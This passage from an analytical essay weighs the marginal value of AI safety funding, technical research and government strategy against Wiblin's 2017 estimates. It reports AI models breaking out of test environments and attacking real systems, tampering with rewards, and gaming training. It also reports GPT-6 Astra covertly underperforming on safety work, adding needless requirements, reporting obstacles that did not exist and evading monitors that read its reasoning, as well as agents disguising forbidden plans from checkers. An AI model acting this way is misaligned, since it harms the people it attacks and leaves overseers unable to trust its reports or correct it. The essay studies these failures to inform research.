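| $1 billion a year, nothing else changed | 15 | 4 | 4 | 23 |
| $1 billion a year, 10% risk, 5% of it removed per doubling | 16 | 4 | 5.4 | 25.4 |

All else equal, an extra dollar does 50 to 100 times less good than in 2017. The chance that an extra $100,000 a year will prevent a serious catastrophe has fallen from about one in 300,000 to between one in 16 million and one in 32 million. That can still be a good use of money. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, even a one in 32 million chance of preventing it saves about 250 lives on average. If only one serious catastrophe in ten would kill everyone, the average is about 25.

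The workforce has grown perhaps 11- to 30-fold while spending has grown 50- to 100-fold, so the value of an extra person has fallen less than the value of an extra dollar.

Wiblin's numbers also imply that this growth has achieved very little. Going from $10 million to $1 billion takes almost seven doublings, and if each removes 1% of the risk, together they have reduced it from 3.2% to about 3%. If the field has accomplished more than that, Wiblin's solvability score was too low.

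The logarithmic rule may exaggerate the fall in value. Under the square-root pattern that Wagner-Döbler found in young fields, a dollar would now do 7 to 10 times less good than in 2017, not 50 to 100 times less. A little evidence from inside the field suggests that returns are holding up. The Counterfactual quotes Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, who wrote that his team had roughly tripled its staff and its grants in a year while the impact per dollar stayed about the same. Under a logarithmic rule, the value of the last dollar would have fallen to a third. But Hazell was judging his own team's grants, and it will be years before anyone knows what they achieved.

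### Could the other scores have risen enough?

A higher estimate of the risk cannot make up the difference. Even if catastrophe were certain, the risk would be only about 32 times Wiblin's estimate of 3.2%. Hilton's estimate of 10% is roughly three times Wiblin's. At 10%, doubling the effort would have to remove 16–32% of the risk, instead of 1%, for a dollar to do as much good as it did in 2017.

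The problem may well be more solvable than it was in 2017. Researchers then had to reason about machines nobody had built, whereas they can now run experiments on systems that misbehave. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate. But the easy early discoveries that Wiblin promised newcomers are presumably gone. Oehlsen thinks transformative AI could arrive within a few years. If she is right, today's research is more likely to concern the systems that will matter, but there is less time to finish it.

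The last row of the table assumes that each doubling now removes 5% of the risk, the rate implied by Cotton-Barratt's example of a fairly hopeful research problem. If the risk is also 10%, the total recovers to 25.4. An extra dollar would then do three to six times less good than in 2017, which is a much smaller fall.

That comparison holds only if the risk itself has changed, not just people's estimates of it. If the risk was 10% all along, Wiblin underrated the value of a dollar in 2017 as much as the value of one today, so that value has still fallen just as steeply. Correcting the estimate would move AI up a ranking of problems, but it wouldn't make AI any more neglected.

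### Compared with what?

80,000 Hours still calls AI risk severely neglected. It thinks about as many people work on the main risks from AI as work for one conservation charity, the Nature Conservancy, which has 3,000–4,000 employees. It also notes that the World Health Organization employs over 8,000. These totals include accountants and press officers, whereas counts of AI safety workers try to include only relevant staff. But each organisation is only one employer in a large field, so a fairer comparison would make AI safety look even smaller.

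AI safety also receives far less money than other fields. Global health receives about $300 billion a year, at least 300 times as much. Wiblin wrote in 2017 that biomedical research received 26,000 times as much as AI safety, which works out at $234 billion. If biomedical funding has not changed since then, it is now 230 to 470 times AI safety funding.

Other causes on the usual shortlist receive less funding. Factory farming receives less than $100 million a year, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges in a footnote that it is more neglected than AI in absolute terms. Coefficient Giving committed $65 million to biosecurity in 2025, less than a fifth of what it committed to AI. Governments also spend money on disease control, so pandemics may not be the more neglected problem overall. But neglect alone can no longer explain why someone would choose AI over these causes.

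A fall in marginal value is easier to see in global health, where grantmakers measure projects against a benchmark. GiveWell granted $418 million in 2025 and expects to grant about $1 billion in 2026, according to *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports that as GiveWell's budget grew, it lowered its minimum for projects from eight times its benchmark to six. Its weakest grants therefore became about a quarter less effective while its spending more than doubled. GiveWell's extra money hardly changes total spending on global health, whereas a single AI safety funder that doubles its budget can come close to doubling the whole field.

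Some people think spending on AI safety should be compared with spending on AI itself. Wiblin reckoned that companies and others spent over 100 times as much on speeding up AI as on making it safe. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public, in November 2026, investors valued that company alone at $1.5 trillion. The Counterfactual, a blog that urges donors to put billions into politics, reports that the AI industry spent $105 million on lobbying the American federal government in 2025, more than 300 times the $310,000 spent by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Not all of the industry's lobbying opposed safety rules.

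80,000 Hours' formula leaves out such ratios and counts only the resources already devoted to the problem. That is reasonable for malaria, since no industry is working to make the disease more dangerous, but it may be wrong for AI. If each new generation of systems needs its own safety research, a field that doubles in size while the technology advances tenfold could be falling behind. That would make the problem bigger or harder, but it would not by itself make the next dollar more useful.

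### Empty corners

AI safety may still have gaps even if the field as a whole is crowded. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on AI policy, wrote *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025) because he thought most of the work that would help had no significant project behind it. His examples include policy advice in important countries that funders have overlooked, and better specifications of how AI models should behave. He blames a shortage of applicants, saying funders rarely receive promising proposals for this work.

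In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched a search for founders, offering from $200,000 to more than $200 million for a new organisation. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* argues that until recently AI had nothing like the certification authorities and accident investigators in aviation, or the independent auditors in finance.

Someone able to fill one of these gaps may be in much the same position as a newcomer in 2017, though funding is already available and suitable people are scarce. A gap is also weaker evidence of an opportunity than it used to be. Now that funders are actively looking for founders, capable people are more likely to have considered the idea and decided against it.

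### Who pays

Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the money in Manifund's table for 2025 and expects to supply 54% in 2026. Most of its money has come from Moskovitz and Tuna. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Tallinn provided the rest. If Moskovitz and Tuna stopped giving, the field could lose half its budget.

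The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor, collapsed in 2022. According to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, longtermist groups lost perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year in expected funding as a result.

Much of the new money will come from people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, as Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is a stake in OpenAI. Donors like these would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but the new donors' fortunes would rise and fall together. A law that slowed AI down could reduce funding for the groups that campaigned for it.

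Some funders have tried to stay financially independent of AI companies. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit AI safety companies, and by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in the companies its policy work might affect.

The concentration of funding also makes the value of an extra dollar harder to estimate. If a small donor pays for a project that Coefficient Giving would have funded anyway, the donation frees Coefficient Giving's money for its next-best grant. A small donor can add more by supporting work that the large funders avoid, for example because it would embarrass them or because their own money comes from AI companies. A score based on the field's total spending does not capture that advantage.

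### Whether the field can absorb billions

The shortage of people that Wiblin saw in 2017 has lasted. In 2023, Open Philanthropy's AI teams were still short of staff rather than funds. Oehlsen wrote in 2026 that staff time was the main limit on her organisation's impact. The same shortage appeared at budgets a hundred times apart, which suggests that it doesn't stop spending from growing, though it may reduce what each dollar achieves.

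Grantmakers are especially scarce. The Counterfactual estimates that the whole field has 30 to 60 of them, and notes that three investigators on Coefficient Giving's technical team handled $140 million in a year. Coefficient Giving has responded by examining proposals faster and making larger grants. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. It also granted $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. One large grant takes less staff time than a hundred small ones, though a mistake on a large grant costs more.

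Small projects can still go unfunded. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announced a $1 million round of grants of $5,000 to $50,000. The organisers received 581 applications, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects received money. If all 33 were among the 91, funding the other 58 at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost less than $2 million, a trivial sum to the largest funders.

Computing and salaries can absorb much more money. Oehlsen encourages grantees to budget for larger experiments and to pay enough to compete with AI companies for staff. The field gains when a researcher leaves a company's product team for a safety group, but not when a researcher gets a large raise to do the same job, though recorded spending rises equally in both cases. The Counterfactual argues that research could not use billions of dollars soon, but that advertising, films and political campaigns could,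 because those industries already exist. Reaching people is harder than spending the money, however. The blog's own example, a recent film about AI, earned about $713,000 in American cinemas.

Much larger sums may be coming. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, says in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that donors enriched by Anthropic and OpenAI might give about $40 billion a year to all causes if they spent a tenth of their assets annually. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $4 billion a year from these donors alone. Its neglectedness score would fall to 2.8, and an extra dollar would do 1/400 as much good as in 2017.

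Nobody knows how quickly the money will arrive. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will use donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose a charity later. Fortune (2026) reports that only about a quarter of the money in these funds reaches charities each year.

Oehlsen concludes that money is worth more now than it will be in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use larger budgets well. That is a good reason for donors to give now rather than wait. But someone choosing between earning money to donate and doing the work themselves has more reason to do the work, because the people expected to become rich from AI can replace a donor far more easily than they can replace an experienced researcher or grantmaker.

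## Technical research as a lever

Funders now spend 50 to 100 times as much on AI safety as they did in 2017, and much of the money pays for technical research. That research lowers the risk of catastrophe only if it succeeds at five steps. Someone must notice a way in which AI systems fail and find a method that prevents it. The method must also work on systems more capable than the ones it was tested on, companies must adopt it, and it must keep working once people use the systems. Experiments from 2026 suggest that finding methods is becoming cheap for failures that researchers can already measure. There is much less evidence of progress on the other four steps, and some safety research may have made AI advance faster.

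### Where the chain can break

If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the whole chain would succeed only 17% of the time. Halving the chance of any one step would halve the chance of the whole chain succeeding.

Developers can miss a failure because nobody thinks of the right test. In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later admitted that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. It had never given a model an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet. Rare failures are hard to catch even with the right test, since a fault that appears once in a million conversations will probably not show up in ten thousand trials.

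Researchers may also notice a failure but not find a remedy in time. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute point out that people would at least know they had failed. The four worry more about a remedy that looks convincing but is wrong.

A remedy that works on today's AI systems may fail on more capable ones, which can misbehave in ways that weaker systems cannot. Developers can't safely test a remedy by giving a powerful system the chance to do serious harm, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results apply to more capable ones.

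Bowkis and colleagues think this is why alignment cannot rely on trial and error the way other sciences do. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave up the idea only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. That mistake did little harm, but developers who wrongly conclude that a powerful system is safe may release it before anyone finds the error.

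Companies may leave a sound method unused if it is expensive or makes a product worse. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by Gray Swan, a safety startup, in December 2026. One set of tests measured how often models cheated to get a good score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. But Google's newest models did best at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing. Attacks succeeded against the best of them 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and against an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. Some of these gaps may come from differences in the models' size or purpose, but they are so large that some companies are probably not using methods their rivals already have, and laws could compel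 them to use those methods.

Finally, a method can stop working after a model is released. Users ask for things nobody tested, attackers adapt, and further training can undo what earlier training achieved. Gray Swan found that safeguards against helping with chemical and biological weapons weaken when people keep trying to get around them.

### The agenda of 2016 and 2017

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), published the year before Wiblin's profile, illustrates five problems with a fictional robot that cleans an office.

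| Problem | How the robot might fail |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route |
| Reward hacking | It switches off its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | It throws away a phone along with the sweet wrappers, because people can't check every decision |
| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
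| Distributional shift | It uses habits it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

The six researchers, who worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, left out superintelligence because they thought extreme scenarios led to needless speculation. They wanted problems that people could experiment on immediately.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses why it is hard to stop a robot from causing unwanted side effects. Designers could penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, but it would then have a reason to stop people from changing them too. They could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing isn't always harmless, for instance if the robot is carrying a heavy box. The answer also depends on how the designers measure change, since a spinning fan could count as constant or as constantly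 changing.

MIRI started from theory instead. Its researchers wanted a mathematical account of how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions, which would apply to an intelligent machine however it was built. One question was how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. In 2024 MIRI gave up technical research for communications and policy, without having solved the problem.

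Few developers now expect a proof of safety. Anthropic thinks it is probably infeasible to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world. It would settle for a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe for a particular use, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the chance of catastrophe.

Wiblin acknowledged in 2017 that new ways of building AI might make the research of the time obsolete. That has happened only in part, and good descriptions of problems seem to have lasted better than particular solutions. Today's developers train language models rather than cleaning robots, and few of them use MIRI's mathematics. But reward hacking and scalable oversight are still central problems, and researchers can now study both in systems that millions of people use.

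### Four kinds of work

Training is the most direct way to change how a system behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers adjust the model until its answers score well. The method's weakness is that a model learns whatever earns the reward. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model because the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to collect a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers.

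Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces a disproportionate share of misalignment to faulty training tasks that a model can cheat on, or cannot complete without cheating. In the spring of 2026, the company found problems in over 10% of its training environments. To see what such faults can do, it trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In cybersecurity simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. No publicly available model that Anthropic tested in the same simulations went as far. This is fairly good evidence that fixing faulty training environments prevents some severe failures. However, human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms.

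Interpretability researchers look for facts, goals and plans in the numbers inside a neural network. If they succeeded, they could check whether a system believed what it was telling people, which behavioral tests can't show directly. When Anthropic examined the model responsible for its worst break-in, this analysis only "weakly suggested" that the model was sometimes more confident in its statements than its internal state warranted. The tools are already useful for training. Researchers can adjust a model's internal representations so that it flatters users less, then train it on the better answers.

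Testing covers both what a system can do and what it tends to do. Developers use tests of ability to decide which precautions they need. OpenAI, for example, tightened its security after finding that its GPT-6 Astra model could discover and exploit unknown software flaws without a person guiding each step. Petri, an automated tool, tests tendencies by acting out long conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. Tests reduce risk only if someone acts on the results, and both kinds can mislead if a model deliberately underperforms or behaves better when it recognizes a test.

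The fourth kind of work is on supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. Researchers have proposed breaking a hard judgment into parts that people can check, or having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. They also use one AI system to monitor another. Anthropic found that its new real-time monitors reliably caught the behavior behind the break-ins. But a monitor that can be misled by the system it watches is least reliable when that system is clever. A different monitor, which read the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the worst case because it concluded from that reasoning that the targets were simulated.

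### Ten failures and 28 researchers

If AI systems could do alignment research themselves, the shortage of researchers that Wiblin saw in 2017 would matter less. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether they can, using ten failures that included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), reward hacking and compliance with harmful requests. Chen was on a fellowship at Anthropic, where Kirchner works.

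For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the trained model on three to five standard benchmarks. The copies could see one another's results and build on them, but they could not use the benchmarks' data or imitate a stronger model. A method failed if it clearly damaged the small model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

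A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and perfect behavior. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one score is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0% overall, rather than the 53% that an ordinary average gives.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always improved behavior in Petri's audits. This is direct evidence that methods developed on one system can work on a larger one. But the original models had only about two to seven billion parameters,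 and even the largest models in this part of the study were far smaller than the systems people worry about.

The comparison with people is less impressive than it first looks. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and gave them up to eight hours to devise a method. The automated researchers did better on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, and overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap, while the human ideas averaged 20%. But Anthropic reports that the best automated method for deception was 20% better than the best human one, so the best human method must have closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

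The people also submitted their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the automated team tried about 150 methods and kept the best. With that many attempts, some of the winner's lead is probably luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and improved on the untrained model, which might not have happened if people had been able to revise their work. Chen and colleagues see the comparison as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. In that division, people choose what to measure, AI systems search for methods, and people refine the results.

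Low cost makes that arrangement attractive. An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour to run, so five of them working for 48 hours cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips used for training. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, or $1,200 for a full eight hours. Giving the automated researchers a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

Chen and colleagues then tested a case closer to the one that will matter, in which a weaker system has to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, using some 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap. The released version of Opus 4.8 had reached 72% after Anthropic's full process. However, Sonnet 5 had been working to improve scores on Petri audits, and the 65% also comes from a Petri audit,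 so it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations than the figures for the small models. Opus 4.8 was also only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5.

The automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in a few they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the system that checked their code. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. They warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that future ones might.

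The study's main limit is that every failure in it already had several good benchmarks. Methods developed against only one benchmark did not generalise. Before this kind of automation can begin on a new failure, someone has to notice the failure and build several sound tests for it.

Bowkis and colleagues had argued three months earlier that the hardest parts of alignment research lack such tests. People have to judge whether all the evidence together shows that a system is safe, and they may be systematically wrong. An AI system trained to win their approval will tend to make the mistakes they are least likely to notice.

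They also worry about evidence that looks independent but isn't. Suppose ten safety tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous system. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten pass it is one in ten billion. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten pass the system if it is false. Then the chance that all ten pass it is at least 5%. Thousands of copies of an AI that does research could produce a lot of evidence with this flaw.

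### What OpenAI and Anthropic conceded

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra's behavior raised about half as many serious warnings as Sol's. OpenAI also added monitoring wherever customers let the model use tools, which takes significant computing power.

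But OpenAI conceded that Astra is harder to monitor. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers or acts. Astra has more control over those notes than Sol had, and is less likely to put incriminating information in them. When OpenAI told it to underperform on tests without getting caught, it succeeded. OpenAI admitted that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", according to Transformer, a publication that covers AI.

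OpenAI's researchers then noticed something like this in real work. On safety tasks, Astra abandoned working solutions, added unnecessary requirements and reported obstacles that did not exist. According to the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the company then gave the model closely matched programming tasks under two descriptions. Astra met about 16% of the hidden criteria when the work looked like research on AI capabilities, and about 10% when it looked like safety research. Its notes usually contained no decision to do worse, and the monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

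Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said there was no evidence of a strategy. He suggested that the model treats such tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing openly. Even if this less sinister explanation is correct, a company that used a model like this for all its research would make slower progress on safety than on its other work, and nobody might notice.

A model that recognises tests also makes it hard to tell whether alignment training has worked. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time in real use but only 0.5% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, developers will measure a rate of 0.95%. If further training only raises that share to 99%, the measured rate will fall to about 0.55%. The developers would see a 43% improvement, though the model would still misbehave 5% of the time in real use.

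OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's awareness of tests limits what its alignment results show. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading monitors in some of them. One remedy is to make tests harder to tell from real use, and Anthropic has developed a measure of how well its audits do this.

Anthropic has made similar concessions. After its models' break-ins, it first said the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew this explanation after finding that the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite strong evidence against it. When researchers edited the record of the worst incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence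 was unambiguous.

Anthropic's newer models do better but still perform poorly. In a simulated version of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so nobody knows what they would have done on the real internet. Anthropic calls alignment unsettled science and supports a coordinated slowdown to give research time to catch up.

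OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or worrying behavior from the previous six months. Companies deserve some credit for such disclosures, which make it easier for other researchers to identify failures. But companies choose what to disclose, and a developer with few published failures may have looked less carefully.

### Was 1% a reasonable guess?

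Wiblin guessed that doubling the effort would remove about 1% of the risk. These experiments help with separate parts of that estimate, but none measures the reduction in risk, because a benchmark for flattery or deception does not measure the chance of a catastrophe.

Suppose half the risk comes from technical failures, and doubling the research would solve a tenth of the problems behind them in time. If the solutions always worked on more capable systems, and companies always adopted them and kept them working, the doubling would remove 5% of the total risk. If each of those three later steps succeeded half the time, it would remove about 0.6%. If only one solution in 20 worked on much more capable systems, and the other two steps still succeeded half the time, it would remove about 0.06%. These inputs are invented, but they show that a 1% reduction is compatible with fairly productive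 research when several later steps can fail.

Chen and colleagues' results support a higher estimate for the research itself, at least for known failures, because automated searches that cost little to run might solve far more than a tenth of them. But bottlenecks like those Thorstad describes would limit the gain. If searching for methods takes a third of all the effort, making it instant raises total output by only half.

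The concessions about Astra and Claude suggest that training can reduce visible misbehavior while making the rest harder to find, which is a reason to lower the estimate for the step to more capable systems. Someone who weighs this heavily could reasonably choose 0.1%, which would lower AI's solvability score from 4 to 2. Someone who expects automated researchers to work on the harder problems too could choose 5%, which would raise it to 5.4. The evidence since 2017 therefore leaves Wiblin's guess roughly in the middle of a wide range, and is more useful for identifying the weak steps than for improving the estimate.

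Risk could rise even if the research worked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. Its models had become much more capable in the meantime. Wiblin's 1% is relative to what the risk would have been without the extra work, which nobody can observe.

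### The charge that safety research speeds up AI

All these estimates assume that safety research does no harm. Critics argue that it has repeatedly helped companies build more powerful systems, mainly citing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, moved to OpenAI and helped develop the technique in 2017 as a way to give machines goals that are hard to write down. Five years later OpenAI used it to turn a language model, which continues a piece of text, into ChatGPT, which answers questions. The commercial success of chatbots then drew huge investment into AI.

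People worried about safety also founded some of the leading companies. OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they wanted to develop AI safely for everyone's benefit, and Wiblin's profile recommended it as a place to do safety research. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, more than three times what Wiblin thought the whole field would spend that year, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. In 2021 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic, with safety as its stated purpose. The two companies now compete to build the most capable models.

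Safety researchers' influence inside AI companies has had limits. In 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. It disbanded the team less than a year later, after both team leaders resigned.

Statistical evidence also suggests that the two kinds of progress are hard to separate. For *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined these scores into a single measure of general capability, which captured about 70% of the variation between models. Then they checked whether more capable models also scored better on safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean more capable models tended to score worse on safety.

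| Safety benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages; used in research on supervision | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
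| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids seeking power in story games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy test | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. A company could train a larger model, report better results on ETHICS or TruthfulQA, and present this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". They found it hard to predict which benchmarks would track capability, so they think researchers should measure the overlap instead of arguing about it.

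These correlations show that capable models do well on certain safety tests. That would be true even if safety researchers had contributed nothing, so the correlations do not show that safety research makes models more capable. A low correlation also does not prove that a test is good. The results are most useful to funders, who can ask whether a project would improve anything that making models bigger would not.

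Defenders of the field reply that companies would soon have invented something like RLHF anyway, since they had every reason to want models that follow instructions. They also argue that the overlap solves the problem of adoption, because companies willingly use a safety method that improves their product, while a law may be needed to make them use one that makes it worse. Defenders add that some research is possible only with access to the most advanced models. Chen and colleagues could test Sonnet 5 on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 only because Anthropic had built both.

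The second reply is convincing for ordinary failures, but companies that adopt whichever methods sell products will first fix the failures that customers notice. A model that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped would also satisfy customers, so their demand would not lead companies to fix it. The argument about access is also weaker than it seems, because outside researchers can study models that safety-minded founders didn't build, if companies or governments give them access.

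A rough calculation shows how much acceleration of AI would cancel the benefit of safety research. Spending on AI safety has doubled every 16 to 19 months since 2017. If this continued and dangerous systems arrived 16 to 19 months earlier, the field would lose one doubling, which is what it gains when funders double its budget today. One researcher in a field of 1,100 adds about a thousandth of a doubling, and would cancel that contribution by bringing those systems forward by about half a day. This calculation leaves out the time that governments would lose to prepare. If each doubling removes just 1% of the risk, a year's acceleration does little harm through lost research.

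Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. For RLHF, historians could look for internal records that show when companies with no particular interest in safety began developing similar methods, and how long they would have needed. For new methods, researchers could apply each one to the same model and report its effect on safety and capability. Chen and colleagues' set-up comes close, but their check rejects only methods that make a model less capable and does not flag those that make it more capable.

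The effect of founding OpenAI and Anthropic is much harder to measure, because nobody can observe the AI industry without them. Their models cheated least in the Gray Swan results, as one would expect if safety-minded founders made a difference, but more money and better engineers would produce the same pattern. The results also don't measure how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive because of the two companies.

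## Government strategy as a lever

A company that knows how to make an AI system safer may still release it too early, because it gains a lot by being first and other people bear most of the risk. Governments could change this by making all companies take the same precautions, and by agreeing with one another not to race. When Wiblin wrote in 2017, hardly anyone had studied how governments could do this. By December 2026 the European Union had binding rules for the most capable models and had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. But there is still little evidence that any law or agreement has made a company's AI safer.

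### Who gains from speed and who bears the risk

Suppose a company could earn $10 billion by releasing a system a year early, but the system has a 0.1% chance of killing five million people and destroying the company, which is worth $1 trillion. The owners' expected loss is $1 billion, so they gain by going ahead. At $10 million a life, the expected loss to everyone else is $50 billion.

Economists call this kind of loss a negative externality, a harm that falls on people who did not cause it. In the research agenda *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) argued that the main risks of advanced AI are externalities. He expected them to be especially hard to manage, because the harm could be extreme, hard to predict, and spread across borders and generations. If a factory poisons a river, a court can make the owners pay, which gives them a reason to be careful. That incentive is weaker for a catastrophe,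 because no company could pay for five million deaths and nobody could sue after an extinction.

Governments can correct externalities at home, but no higher authority can make them consider the harm they do to one another. A country that expects military power from AI has as much reason to hurry as any company. *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a race between governments could make war between great powers more likely.

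Dafoe thought the right institutions might be almost enough on their own to deal with these risks, and that without them the world might need "a technical miracle". This probably overstates what institutions can do. A law can require companies to use a safety method that already exists, or stop them from releasing a system until they have one, but it can't guarantee that anyone will find one.

### Five questions from 2017

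Wiblin listed five questions for strategy research, and Dafoe's agenda, published a year later, made them more specific.

| Wiblin's question | Some of what Dafoe asked |
|---|---|
| How can countries and companies avoid an arms race? | Is a race more dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead? Could an outside body verify an agreement? |
| How can they keep AI from destabilising warfare? | Could AI reward whoever strikes first, or make a crisis escalate faster than people can manage? |
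| What should governments do if machines displace workers quickly? | If a country taxes AI companies to support those workers, will the companies move elsewhere? |
| How should people choose the goals of a system that will transform society? | What values do people share, and which institutions would serve them best? |
| When will AI reach particular abilities? | How can researchers measure progress, and how far can they trust forecasts? |

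In 2017 Wiblin pointed to early research on arms races, on the effects of sharing AI research openly, and on how to judge an AI policy. He said so little research existed that a single paper could be a huge contribution. Dafoe was still drafting his agenda when he told Wiblin, in 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, that "almost a dozen" people worked at his new research centre in Oxford.

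Dafoe wanted the field to prepare for an emergency in which a leading company concludes that, with a big push, it could build a system with superhuman abilities in 6 to 24 months, perhaps in hacking, persuasion or AI research itself. The company would not know which abilities would come first or how to build the system safely. Dafoe wanted researchers to work out in advance what they would advise the company and governments to do, and what international arrangements would need to be in place by then.

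He described four ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Systems could pursue goals that conflict with human values. A great power could start a war because it feared AI was about to put it at a rival's mercy. Rulers could use surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons to make a dictatorship nearly impossible to overthrow. Countries and companies could also gradually give up everything else they cared about to keep up with competitors. Alignment research mainly addresses the first of these dangers.

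### A race between two teams

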